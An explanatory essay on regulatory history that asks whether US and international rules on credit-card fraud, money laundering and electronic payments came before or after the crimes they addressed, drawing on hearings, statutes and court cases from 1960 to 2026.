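# Has Financial-Crime Regulation Ever Arrived Before the Crime It Targeted?

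## What would count as a rule arriving before the crime?

Financial crime includes money laundering and payment fraud, which both involve moving money but have separate bodies of law. Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime so that they appear to have a lawful origin. For instance, a drug dealer might put cash through a restaurant's till so that it looks like payment for dinners. Payment fraud means using theft or deceit to get at someone else's money or run up debts in their name. Rules against both have a reputation for coming late, after a scandal or a jump in losses. Whether they deserve that reputation depends a good deal on which dates are compared.

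### Two bodies of law

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are the duties that lawmakers place on intermediaries, the firms through which a payment must pass. Lawmakers rely on these firms for much of the detection because launderers do not report themselves and the police cannot watch every account.

The global standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that ministers of its member countries set up in 1989, at first to deal with drug money. Each country has to write FATF's standards, called Recommendations, into its own law, and FATF and its regional sister bodies assess how well it has done so. The text that FATF (2012) adopted in February 2012 and updated in June 2019 requires banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The first duty, called customer due diligence, is the most elaborate. A bank may not keep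 anonymous accounts. It has to check who the customer is against independent documents, find out who really owns a corporate customer, learn what the account is for, and keep watching for transactions that do not fit. The checks apply when an account opens, when a one-off transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros, and whenever the bank suspects laundering or doubts the documents it already holds.

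In the United States the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the main AML law, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April 2026 covers eleven kinds of firm, including banks, casinos, dealers in precious metals and operators of credit card systems. The Act requires a covered firm to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit.

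Laundering costs a bank nothing directly and may even earn it fees, so the law has to give banks a motive to stop it through duties and penalties. A fraudulent payment, by contrast, causes a loss that the account holder, the bank or the shop must bear. Payment law decides who bears it, usually according to whether the account holder consented. A payment made without that consent is unauthorised. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a deceived victim sends the money personally, so the payment counts as authorised. A firm that bears the loss has a reason to spend money on stopping the crime even if no regulator orders it to.

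### Four dates

Judging whether a rule came early requires four dates. First use is the date of the earliest known case of the crime. The routine date is when the crime has become common practice among criminals and its losses appear in statistics, which marks the start of a crime wave. The rule date is when lawmakers or regulators adopt the text. The enforcement date is when the rule first costs someone money or forces them to change what they do.

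A rule is anticipatory if its rule date falls before the routine date. It is reactive if it comes after the crime has become routine or has caused a scandal. A third type, the extension, occurs when a regulator or court interprets an existing rule to cover a new product, without new legislation. The rule date for an extension is the date of that interpretation, so an extension can be either anticipatory or reactive.

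Almost no rule would pass a test that required it to precede first use, because lawmakers normally need at least one case before they can describe the conduct they want to stop. Such a test could not distinguish early rules from late ones. The enforcement date matters because a rule that sat unused until the wave had passed can hardly have held much back, though it may have been early on paper.

The date a crime became routine is the least certain. The other dates are tied to documented events, such as an arrest, a vote or a fine. A crime becomes routine gradually, so two careful people can choose dates several years apart.

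### Credit cards in the mail

Banks in the United States began to issue credit cards in the late 1950s. In its first year, BankAmericard, the Bank of America card that later became Visa, had problems with stolen cards and dishonest merchants, according to Mental Floss' *The Disastrous Story of the First Credit Cards*. Time's *High Finance* reported another early case, in which Joseph Miraglia, a 19-year-old office clerk, ran up $10,000 in hotel and travel bills in under a month, partly on a card that the issuer admitted sending by mistake. A law review note, *Credit -- Credit Cards -- Civil and Criminal Liability for Unauthorized or Fraudulent Use* (Martzell, 1960), discussed the subject. The first criminal use of credit cards therefore came no later than 1960.

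The crime that Congress eventually dealt with was more specific, and a business decision made it possible. A card was worth little to shoppers unless shops accepted it, and shops would not sign up for a card that few people carried, so banks mailed cards to people who had not asked for them. According to the historian Sean Vanatta's *Plastic Capitalism* (2024), the chairman of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, said in January 1967 that its plan could not have succeeded on applications alone. Half of the card-issuing banks in an American Bankers Association survey had entered the business solely because of competitors, and only 54 percent checked a customer's credit before mailing a card, according to Vanatta's article in Financial History (2024). In March 1970, *A Little Gift from Your Friendly Banker*, by the journalist Paul O'Neil, put the total at more than 100 million cards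 in four years.

Thomas McIntyre, a senator from New Hampshire, explained in the Senate debate of 15 April 1970 why credit cards mailed to people who weren't expecting them were close to ideal for a thief (Congressional Record, 1970). Each card already had an account number and lacked only a signature. The intended recipient did not know it was coming and so could not report it missing. One issuer had even printed "Valuable credit card enclosed" on the envelope.

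Theft of credit cards from the mail became routine between 1966 and 1969. Chicago has a claim to the earliest date. A mass mailing there in 1966 cost the banks between $6 million and $12 million, and prosecutors eventually indicted thirty business owners and charged many other people with stealing cards from the mail, according to The National's *At least the criminal credit card fiasco of 1966 had an upside*. National figures conflict. David Kurlander, in an essay on the politics of the cards, gives about $100 million in fraudulent charges for 1966 alone. Time's *Hazards*, an undated report from when 70 million cards were in circulation, had thieves taking 60,000 cards a year and charging an average of $500 on each, or $30 million in total. Another Time report estimated the same sum for 1970 from fifteen oil companies alone. None of these numbers deserves much weight by itself. Still, by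 December 1969 the problem was clear enough that the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency devoted hearings largely to theft from the mail, published as *Unsolicited Credit Cards* (1969). A few months later, some of the larger stores in Washington were complaining of card losses 37 to 50 percent above the previous year's.

The law also left cardholders liable for some unauthorized charges. Dees (1971), in *Consumer Protection -- Credit Card Protection Under the Truth in Lending Act*, explains that the terms on most cards made the holder liable for every charge until the company learned of the loss. In one case, a Texaco customer left a card at a service station, failed to report it, and four months later received a bill for $570 in charges made by other people. The court made the customer pay, reasoning that the company had offered a contract by sending the card and that the customer had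 accepted the printed terms by using it.

Congress changed both things on 26 October 1970, in the same statute that contains the Bank Secrecy Act. Issuers could now send a card only in response to a request or application, or to renew or replace one that the holder had already accepted. The holder's liability for unauthorised use was capped at $50, and it was zero if the holder had never accepted the card or had already reported it missing. To collect the $50, the issuer had to prove that it had warned the holder of the liability and supplied a prestamped form for reporting a loss. To collect more, it had to prove that the disputed charge was authorised. Dees expected that few issuers would bother to sue, and that they would absorb the losses and pass some on in higher charges.

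The ban took effect that same day and the cap on 24 January 1971. The January date is a reasonable enforcement date for the cap, because from then on a cardholder could refuse to pay more than the cap and leave the rest of the loss with the company, without any inspector being involved. It is a weaker choice for the ban, which somebody had to police. The American credit-card rules were reactive, by at least a year and perhaps by four, since first use came by 1960, the routine date falls between 1966 and 1969, the rule came in October 1970 and enforcement began in January 1971.

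### How the verdict moves

That verdict holds for one crime and one rule. Other pairings from the same history give different answers.

| Crime | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse of mailed cards, routine by 1966–69 | Federal ban and $50 cap, 1970 | Reactive |
| The same | Florida's State Credit Card Crime Act, 1967 | Reactive if Chicago sets the routine date; anticipatory if the national position in 1969 does |
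| The card-fraud surge of the early 1980s, including counterfeits | The $50 cap, 1970 | Anticipatory |
| Shopping with a stolen card | Federal mail-fraud statute | Failed extension, 1974 |

The Florida statute, which appears in a prosecution that Leagle reports, covered fraudulent use of a card and possession of one that had gone astray. As a criminal law, it did not restrict the mailings or determine who paid for the losses. A few states had instead limited cardholders' liability. The Congressional Record mentions limits of $100 in Massachusetts and, in Illinois, $75 for cards with a signature panel and $25 for cards without one. Counting only federal law makes American lawmakers look slower than they do when state laws are included.

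The third row is the hardest to reduce to a single answer. According to 1983 congressional testimony summarised by NCJRS (1983), the US Justice Department's library service, card fraud had been rising far faster than legitimate card use, through counterfeits, lost and stolen cards, and cards intercepted in the post. The cap came more than a decade before that rise. It settled in advance that issuers would bear the loss, but it evidently did not keep losses down, so a rule can be early without being effective.

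Prosecutors tried to extend the mail fraud law in *United States v. Maze* and failed. They charged a man who had used another person's card at motels in several states, arguing that the scheme was mail fraud because the motels would mail the sales slips to the bank. The Supreme Court held that the mailings were not closely enough connected to the scheme, according to FindLaw's summary. Extending an old rule is quick when it works, but the outcome depends on a court that may see the crime differently from the prosecutor.

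### Two traps

Anyone who sorts cases in this way knows how each one ended, which makes early warnings look clearer. Betty Furness, President Johnson's adviser on consumer affairs, attacked unsolicited credit cards in August 1967 and told bankers in September to stop sending them. In November she testified before the House Committee on Banking and Currency, whose hearings on *Unsolicited Bank Credit Cards* (1967) considered a bill to ban them. Congress banned them three years later, which can make it seem that everyone could have known.

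The people at the hearing had less evidence. Andrew Brimmer of the Federal Reserve advised the same committee against any legislation, as Kurlander recounts, and the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agreed that it was premature. Brimmer reasonably argued that a ban would protect the banks that had already mailed their cards from those that had not. A Federal Reserve study of July 1968 then found fewer than 2 percent of card users in arrears, but that finding concerned debt and had little bearing on theft. Critics of the mailings also mixed debt with theft. Furness's testimony dwelt on people who would spend beyond their means, and Wright Patman, the committee's chairman, objected to debt replacing thrift. Even the bill that Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin introduced in January 1969 only let the Federal Reserve set conditions for the mailings. The outright ban came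 later, as McIntyre's amendment.

The sceptics were not simply unlucky either. Brimmer assured the committee that banks had screened their lists adequately in the same year the bankers' own survey found that barely half of the banks checked credit. A fair judgement of any early warning has to consider what its opponents knew and could have found out, and what else the people who gave it were warning about at the time.

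The other trap is that prevented crimes leave no statistics. After October 1970, banks no longer mailed unsolicited cards that could be stolen, but nobody can count the thefts this prevented. The total for card fraud can't be used to estimate them, since it also changes with the number of cards in use and with new methods such as counterfeiting. The problem is worst for anticipatory rules. A reactive rule can be compared with the bad year before it, but a rule that came early and worked may leave the same record as a rule against a danger that was never going to arise. A list of known crime waves will therefore tend to miss the successes. The lack of evidence also lets regulators claim credit for any decade with little crime.

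The partial remedy is to compare the results with those for a similar product or a neighbouring state that the rule did not cover. Such a comparison was nearly possible for unsolicited cards. In April 1970 the Federal Trade Commission moved against unsolicited cards from oil companies, shops and most other issuers, but its rule did not reach banks. If that arrangement had lasted, the difference between thefts of bank cards and thefts of petrol cards would have given a rough measure of what a ban prevents. McIntyre thought the gap created unfair competition and urged the Senate to close it, and Congress did so by the end of October.

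## Which money-laundering rules came after a scandal?

The October 1970 statute that banned unsolicited credit cards also contained the Bank Secrecy Act. Most of the large anti-money-laundering rules since then have a similar history, in which a scandal made an old crime embarrassing and lawmakers acted within a year or two. American regulators tried once to act before a scandal, in December 1998, and gave up fifteen weeks later.

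### Secret accounts and the Bank Secrecy Act

The scandal of the late 1960s concerned secret bank accounts abroad, mainly in Switzerland. Robert Morgenthau, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, traced several kinds of crime to them. Time's *The Scandal of Secret Swiss Bank Accounts* reported that an American company had paid kickbacks to employees of military clubs overseas through a Swiss bank. Morgenthau was also investigating Manufacturers Hanover Trust, whose Wall Street branch had handled millions skimmed from Saigon's black market. Wright Patman, the committee chairman who had attacked the credit-card mailings, opened a hearing on the accounts in 1968 by listing abuses that included tax evasion, stolen Treasury bills and fraudulent defence contracts.

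The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 was reactive, whichever year one picks as the start of the laundering wave, because the practice was already routine. *Bank Records and Foreign Transactions*, the House Committee on Banking and Currency's March 1970 report, describes couriers who carried cash out of the country for 2 to 5 percent of the sum, and cases that investigators had been working on for years. The committee called foreign accounts a "cleansing agent" for "hot" money, a few years before Watergate made "laundering" the usual word.

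The bill dealt with Americans, because Congress could not order a Swiss bank to open its books. Banks would have to keep copies of cheques, record who could use each account, and report large cash transactions to the Treasury. Anyone taking more than $5,000 in cash across the border at one time would have to report it, and Americans who dealt with foreign banks would have to keep records or file reports. The committee insisted that none of this was new. Most banks already kept such records, and the problem was that a few large ones had stopped photocopying cheques. The Treasury had also required cash reports for years under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law, so the bill extended an existing duty and gave it a firmer legal basis. The case for the domestic rules was weaker than the case for the foreign ones. Witnesses at the hearings said little about how domestic reports would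 help them win cases, and they were already winning some.

Over Patman's objection, the committee exempted domestic transactions under $500 from the record-keeping duties. He warned that criminals might routinely use cheques for $499.99. Launderers eventually used the same method to avoid a different threshold, the $10,000 above which the Treasury required cash reports.

### Fifteen years on paper

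Prosecutors brought occasional cases under the Act in the 1970s, but it had little effect on how banks handled cash until February 1985. That month the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to a felony for exchanging $1.22 billion in cash with nine foreign banks without reporting it to the tax authorities. Much of the cash was in notes of $20 or less. Bank officials told reporters that they had misread a five-year-old regulation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*. The fine was $500,000, or about 41 cents for every $1,000 the bank had not reported. The House committee had proposed that figure as the maximum in 1970 because it feared that criminals would treat anything smaller as a business cost.

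The bank had also taken $7.3 million in cash over four years from relatives of Gennaro Angiulo, who law enforcement officials believed ran New England's most powerful crime network. A branch manager had put the family on a list of customers exempt from reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Assail 'Abysmal' Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering* describes a Senate hearing in March at which senators were as angry with the supervisors as with the bank. C.T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office examined national banks, admitted that many examiners did not know the reporting law well. Examiners in Massachusetts had ignored warnings from other Treasury officials in 1982, and Conover could not explain why.

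The rise in reporting that followed is the best evidence of how little the Act had done. The tax authorities received 68,218 cash reports in January 1985. About a year later they were receiving more than 270,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986), though Congress had not yet changed the law. Americans can hardly have quadrupled their use of cash in a year. Banks had probably been leaving out most of the transactions they should have reported, and frightened banks were probably also reporting many they didn't need to. The number of reports doesn't show how much laundering stopped.

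Other banks had similar gaps in their reporting. Crocker National Bank of San Francisco paid $2.25 million over 7,877 unreported transactions. The Los Angeles Times' *Crocker Fined $2 Million; Kept Cash Dealings Quiet* reported that $3.43 billion of the cash involved came through six banks in Hong Kong. Bank of America then paid $4.75 million, the largest civil penalty under the Act up to that time, although a Treasury official said there was no sign that the bank itself had engaged in crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*.

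### Laundering becomes a crime

Until 1986 federal law punished the crime that produced the money and the failure to file a report, but not money laundering itself. Congress made laundering a crime in the Money Laundering Control Act of October 1986, twenty months after the Boston plea, as part of a much larger drug bill. The Act made it illegal to carry out a financial transaction knowing that it involved the proceeds of crime, if the proceeds came from a listed offence. It also made it illegal to knowingly handle more than $10,000 of such money, even without any attempt to disguise it.

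The same 1986 Act banned the practice Patman had expected, splitting deposits to avoid a report. Before the Act, a dealer with $45,000 in cash could make five deposits of $9,000 at different branches, and no bank had to report any of them. Courts had disagreed about whether the depositor was breaking the law. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler with a large casino debt, was later convicted under the ban after going from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year.

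The first global standard was also a response to the cocaine trade. The G7 created FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989, and FATF issued its forty recommendations the following year. By then traffickers had been moving drug cash through banks on a large scale for about a decade. FATF's *The Forty Recommendations* (2001), which reproduces the 1996 revision, recommends that countries make laundering a crime and places much the same basic duties on banks as the 2012 text. The 1996 revision also widened the offence from drug money to the proceeds of serious crime, and added an early recommendation on new technologies.

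The United States added the remaining rules over the next few years. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), whose customers included drug traffickers. According to FinCEN, Congress authorised the Treasury in 1992 to set minimum standards for anti-money-laundering programmes. From April 1996 banks had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including any that were out of character for the customer and had no reasonable explanation.

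### The "know your customer" proposal

A bank can only recognise a transaction as out of character if it knows what is normal for the customer, and no federal rule required banks to find that out. On 7 December 1998 the four federal agencies that supervised banks and savings institutions proposed such a rule. The idea had some support in Congress, where two months earlier the House had taken up the *Money Laundering Deterrence Act of 1998* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1998), which had a section on issuing "know your customer" regulations.

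Under the version in the FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999), which was almost the same as the other agencies' versions, a bank would have had to:

- determine who its customers were and where their money came from;
- determine which transactions were normal and expected for each of them;
- monitor accounts for transactions that did not fit, and report the suspicious ones under the existing rules.

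The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) received 254,394 comments on the rule in ninety days, of which 105 were in favour. Most came from private citizens who saw the rule as an invasion of privacy. Some also argued that the FDIC had no authority to issue it, that customers would pay for it and that it would not stop laundering. The banks that commented all opposed it. They cited the cost to small banks, the risk of losing customers to brokers and other firms the rule didn't cover, and the distraction from preparing their computers for the year 2000. They also said they already knew their customers.

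The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS withdrew the proposal on 23 March 1999, acknowledging an unprecedented number of comments in their joint statement, *Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rule* (1999). A month later, Gregory Nojeim of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) testified before a House subcommittee against both the withdrawn proposal and the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties. Congress had moved from discussing whether to add a duty to hearing arguments against existing ones.

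Some of the banks' objections were good. A rule for banks alone would push suspect customers elsewhere, and many banks did keep informal profiles of their customers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* notes. But the claim that the rule would not work had no more evidence than the claim that it would.

The proposal came before the next scandal but, like the other rules here, after the crime itself, since laundering had been routine for decades. A quarter of a million people could imagine a bank clerk studying their deposits, but nobody could point to a recent scandal that the proposal would have prevented.

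### October 2001

Two more attempts followed before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2000 Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy Treasury secretary, presented a bill to let the Treasury restrict dealings with foreign countries and banks it considered laundering risks. Eizenstat (2000) tied the bill to a scandal from the previous autumn, when reports emerged about millions of dollars in Russian criminal proceeds. A House committee approved it 31 to 1 in June, according to U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress* (2000), and in July the ACLU urged the full House to reject it. The bill did not become law, and Senator John Kerry reintroduced a version in 2001.

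The other bill came out of an investigation by Senator Carl Levin's subcommittee into correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another. A foreign bank with a correspondent account in New York can give its customers access to the American payment system. The investigators found drug traffickers, corrupt officials and crime syndicates using this access. Some of the foreign banks were shell banks, which have a licence but no physical presence anywhere. Levin and Charles Grassley introduced their bill, the *Money Laundering Abatement Act* (U.S. Senate, 2001), on 3 August 2001. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing on money laundering for 12 September.

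The Senate Banking Committee met on 26 September 2001, two weeks later than planned. Senator Grassley told the committee that the bills were "not full of hastily assembled items", and the hearing transcript, *The Administration's National Money Laundering Strategy for 2001* (2002), supports him. On 26 October, 45 days after the attacks, the President signed the USA PATRIOT Act, whose Title III deals with money laundering. Title III's main provisions can be matched with earlier texts.

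| Provision of Title III | Where it stood before 11 September |
|---|---|
| Treasury power to impose "special measures" on foreign banks and countries, up to closing their US accounts | In the bill a House committee approved in June 2000, and in Kerry's 2001 bill |
| Ban on US accounts for foreign shell banks | In the Levin–Grassley bill |
| Extra checks on accounts held for foreign banks and wealthy foreigners | In the Levin–Grassley bill, for banks only |
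| Seizure of a criminal's money from a foreign bank's US account | In the Levin–Grassley bill |
| Foreign bribery and embezzlement as grounds for a US laundering charge | In the Levin–Grassley bill |
| Duty to verify customers' identity | Close to the first duty in the 1998 proposal |
| Compulsory AML programmes | A power the Treasury had held since 1992 |

Congress changed the drafts in those weeks, as Levin explained in a Senate speech on 25 October (Congressional Record, 2001). It extended the extra checks from banks to securities firms, insurers and money transmitters. It also extended the shell-bank ban to securities firms, so that a bank could not keep its shell-bank clients by moving them to a brokerage it owned.

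The drafters had not foreseen the attack, and Grassley said that before September he would have talked only about drug money. The drafters had other criminals in mind when they identified a weakness in the banking system that terrorists could also use. As an example, Levin cited testimony from the trial over the 1998 embassy bombings. An associate of Osama bin Laden said he had received $250,000 by wire in Texas in the early 1990s, from a Sudanese bank that bin Laden partly owned, and had used it to buy bin Laden an aeroplane. It is doubtful that the new rules would have caught the September hijackers. The staff of the 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that nothing in the hijackers' banking should have led a bank to report them.

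Public and bank resistance had both disappeared. The American Bankers Association said in a statement quoted by UPI (2001) that it "strongly supports" the effort, less than three years after the industry had unanimously opposed the 1998 proposal. The most disliked part of that proposal, the duty to work out what is normal for each customer, took longer to return. FinCEN adopted something close to it in 2016, telling banks to understand the purpose of each customer relationship and build a risk profile from it.

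Enforcement lagged too. Levin told the Senate that all financial institutions would now need anti-money-laundering programmes. The House committee had listed pawnbrokers as financial institutions in 1970, but they are still not among the eleven kinds of firm in FinCEN's 2026 proposal on these programmes.

### Why rules follow scandals

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less separately. Officials notice some problems and ignore others, while specialists work out proposals, often for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them. Occasionally all three line up and a "policy window" opens briefly, letting people with a proposal ready attach it to whatever problem has everyone's attention.

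Title III fits Kingdon's account almost perfectly. The administration's draft of 19 September had no money-laundering title. In another part of the Congressional Record (2001), Patrick Leahy, who negotiated for the Senate, listed money laundering among the senators' additions and complained that the House version of 12 October still lacked strong provisions on it. Levin, Kerry and Grassley had the text, and Kerry told the September hearing that this was the best opportunity they had ever had. The 1986 Act passed as part of a drug bill in much the same way. Kingdon's account also covers 1998, when the regulators had a proposal but the public did not recognise a problem.

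The bill of 2000 is a harder case. It followed a recent scandal, had a finished text and won an overwhelming committee vote, but it still failed. The Congressional Research Service's *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001* says only that support had been insufficient until the attacks. A defender of Kingdon can reply that the mood was wrong, but if the mood is judged by whether the bill passed, the theory fits any outcome and would not have helped anyone in June 2000 predict the result. The theory is more useful as a description of what advocates should do while they wait.

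Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is less sympathetic to this pattern, first in work on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and later in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). Romano argues that in a crisis, legislators know little about what went wrong and are under great pressure to act. They adopt proposals that advocates had prepared for other purposes, which may fit the new problem badly, and the resulting law is very hard to revise after the crisis. Romano proposes that such laws expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

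The way Congress passed the PATRIOT Act closely fits Romano's account. Senator Russell Feingold, who voted against it, recalled that the administration sent its draft on 19 September and wanted it passed on the 21st. The Senate skipped its usual committee markup, and the two chambers never held a formal conference. The laundering provisions came from existing proposals, and the hijackers' unremarkable banking suggests that they fit the attacks poorly. But those provisions had been through more hearings and investigation than most ordinary legislation, contrary to what Romano's account would lead one to expect. The House had passed a separate laundering bill by 412 votes to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Poised to OK Money Laundering Bill*, and it passed the whole Act by 357 to 66. Most of the dispute was about surveillance.

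Congress put a four-year limit on many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers. Title III, on money laundering, had only a clause that let Congress end it by joint resolution from late 2004, and Congress repealed that clause the same year. Romano seems to be right that crisis laws are hard to revisit.

In a series of papers from the late 1970s on, the economist Edward Kane described a "regulatory dialectic" in which a rule imposes a cost, the people who bear it find a way round, regulators respond with another rule, and the cycle starts again. Firms usually adapt faster than regulators because they lose money every day they delay. Kane wrote mainly about banks escaping limits on interest rates, but criminals have at least as strong a motive to avoid rules.

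The cash-report rule went through Kane's full cycle. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers split their deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress banned that practice in 1986. The Ratzlaf decision then made the ban harder to enforce, and Congress amended the law. Correspondent accounts followed a similar pattern. Levin testified that after the United States barred its banks from dealing with Sudanese banks in the mid-1990s, bin Laden's bank could still reach American banks through an account at another foreign bank. Title III therefore also requires American banks to take reasonable steps to prevent shell banks from gaining access indirectly.

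Kane's account fits 1970 to 1985 less well. Launderers hardly needed a way round a rule that banks were not following and examiners were not checking, so the delay came from neglect. Legislators can also anticipate evasion, as Patman did with the $499.99 cheque and Congress did when it extended the shell-bank ban to brokerages. Congress closed that gap before anyone had used it, although the rest of the law was reactive.

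### What haste cost

FATF's response to the September 11 attacks is the clearest example of the problems caused by making rules quickly. At the end of October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks, it held an extraordinary meeting in Washington and issued eight special recommendations on terrorist financing. Countries were to criminalise terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets and ensure that wire transfers carried the sender's name. The eighth recommendation concerned non-profit organisations, which the Forty Recommendations did not cover. It described them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse and told countries to ensure that terrorists could not misuse them.

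Al-Qaeda did raise money through charities, as the 9/11 Commission later found. But the recommendation made a claim about a whole sector, from village schools to the Red Cross, with no instruction to find out which organisations were at risk. Some governments used it to justify tighter control of groups they disliked. Banks became wary of charities that sent money to conflict zones. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profits, about two-thirds of US organisations working abroad reported trouble with their banks, such as delayed transfers. Sanctions law and large fines also made banks cautious, so the recommendation was not the only cause.

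FATF wrote the first version of its nonprofit rule in seven weeks but didn't make a major correction until June 2016, almost fifteen years later. That revision dropped the statement that the sector was particularly vulnerable and told countries to concentrate on the organisations at real risk. FATF revised the text again in 2023 to ask for focused and proportionate measures.

Even so, there is a serious case for acting fast. Proponents of the American rules had tried a slower approach in 1998 and 2000 without success, so waiting for a calmer time might well have delayed the rules until another attack. The quickly passed law also included some safeguards. Senator Phil Gramm, long wary of the bills, argued at the September hearing that the Treasury should have to act through regulations open to public comment. Under the final law, most special measures expire after 120 days unless the Treasury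 issues a regulation, and it cannot close a foreign bank's accounts until it has issued a final regulation.

The defence is stronger for Title III than for the recommendation on charities. Levin's provisions had years of investigation behind them and needed the crisis mainly to get enough votes in Congress. FATF had not dealt with charities before and had to learn about the sector after the rule was in force.

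## Did electronic-payment law arrive before electronic-payment fraud?

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when the United States had about 10,000 cash machines and nobody had measured the fraud at them. No scandal like the one at the First National Bank of Boston had prompted it. That makes the Act the strongest American candidate for a payment law that came before the crime. But Congress had only thieves using other people's cards in mind, and the Act does little for a customer who is tricked into sending the money.

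### The commission of 1974

In the 1960s American banks feared that they would receive more paper cheques than they could process. Electronic fund transfer (EFT), which moves money between accounts by computer message, looked like a cheaper way to pay. The term covered cash machines, shop terminals and the direct deposit of wages. On 28 October 1974 Congress created the National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers to study EFT. The statute, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2011), gave the commission 26 members, including the heads of the main banking agencies or their delegates.

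Congress asked the commission to recommend whatever laws EFT would need and listed nine things to consider, such as competition between banks, convenience, privacy and consumers' legal rights. Fraud was not on the list. *Checks and Balances*, Gili Vidan's (2020) history of the commission, describes members who were unsure of their purpose. At the first meeting, in February 1976, they could not settle whether to write standards for the industry or judge the systems banks were already installing. One member abstained from the vote on the executive director because he did not know what the objectives were.

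In early 1975 Senator William Proxmire proposed a moratorium on EFT until the commission had reported. The Comptroller of the Currency had just decided that terminals were not bank branches, which freed banks from limits on where they could put them. Opponents of the moratorium answered that without experiments the commission would have nothing to study. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard professor, objected that the bill covered any device that worked by electronic impulses, including the telephone. The bill died in committee. Proxmire was probably right that the system would be harder to change once banks had paid for it, but Oettinger was also right that nobody could yet write a statute defining what banks should stop doing.

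In October 1976 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast "Dial 'E' for Embezzlement", a segment showing how easily a thief could exploit the new systems. The next month an Associated Press story invited readers to write to the commission, and more than 6,000 letters arrived in about a week. Many writers valued cancelled cheques as proof of payment and dreaded having to correct a computer's mistake. The commission's consultant classified some of the objections as fears rather than rational concerns. Vidan argues that the commission interpreted the letters on the assumption that electronic payment was inevitable. Still, the writers' worry about correcting computer errors anticipated the disputes that followed.

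The commission's final report, in October 1977, covered privacy, competition and the siting of terminals as well as theft. It recommended that customers pay nothing for unauthorised withdrawals unless the bank could prove that their own negligence, such as writing the secret number on the card, had contributed substantially. Congress kept the burden of proof on the bank but dropped the negligence test.

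President Carter signed the Act on 10 November 1978 as one title of a much larger banking law. That law was partly a reaction to the scandal over Bert Lance, Carter's budget director, who had resigned in 1977 over his conduct as a banker in Georgia, and it restricted what banks could lend to their own officers. The payment rules therefore passed as part of a more urgent bill, much as the laundering offence did in the drug bill of 1986.

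### Who pays for a stolen cash card

The Act protects consumers' accounts. A textbook chapter, *Electronic Funds Transfers*, lists the transactions the Act covers: those at cash machines and shop terminals, direct deposits and withdrawals, and transfers by telephone or computer. The Act does not cover cheques, nor does it cover wire transfers, which banks and companies use for large sums.

Congress defined an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. If a customer lends a friend a card and its number, all the friend's withdrawals count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the friend may no longer use the account.

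When a card is lost or stolen, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly the customer reports it:

- Within two business days of learning of the loss, the customer pays at most $50.
- After that, the customer pays at most $500.
- If the customer ignores a statement that shows the theft for more than 60 days, there is no limit on what the customer can lose to later withdrawals.

The bank can charge the higher amounts only for withdrawals that it can show an earlier report would have prevented.

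Suppose a thief steals a card on a Monday in May, and the owner, who had written the PIN on it, notices the same evening. The thief withdraws $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. On 1 June the bank sends a statement showing both withdrawals, and in August the thief withdraws another $1,000.

| Owner tells the bank | Thief has taken | Owner pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | $100 | $50 | $50 |
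| Friday | $700 | $500 | $200 |
| 1 September | $1,700 | $1,500 | $200 |

On Friday the owner would owe $50 for Tuesday's theft and $600 for Thursday's, but the cap limits the total to $500. By September the 60 days have run out, so the owner also bears all of the August withdrawals. The number written on the card makes no difference, because Regulation E, the Federal Reserve's detailed rules under the Act, does not let a bank charge customers more for being careless. A customer who reports late can lose more under these tiers than under the flat $50 cap for credit cards, but the tiers give people a reason to report a theft quickly, which is the cheapest way to stop it.

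The burden of proof probably matters more than the amounts. If a customer denies making a withdrawal, the bank must show that the customer authorised it or that the conditions for charging the customer apply. The bank must normally finish its investigation within ten business days, or provisionally refund the money and take up to 45 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over most of Regulation E from the Federal Reserve in 2011 and kept this structure.

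### How early the Act was

Criminals had begun to exploit electronic payments by 1976 at the latest, the year of the *60 Minutes* broadcast. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act became law in November 1978. Its limits on customers' losses took effect on 8 February 1979, and most of its other provisions did so in May 1980.

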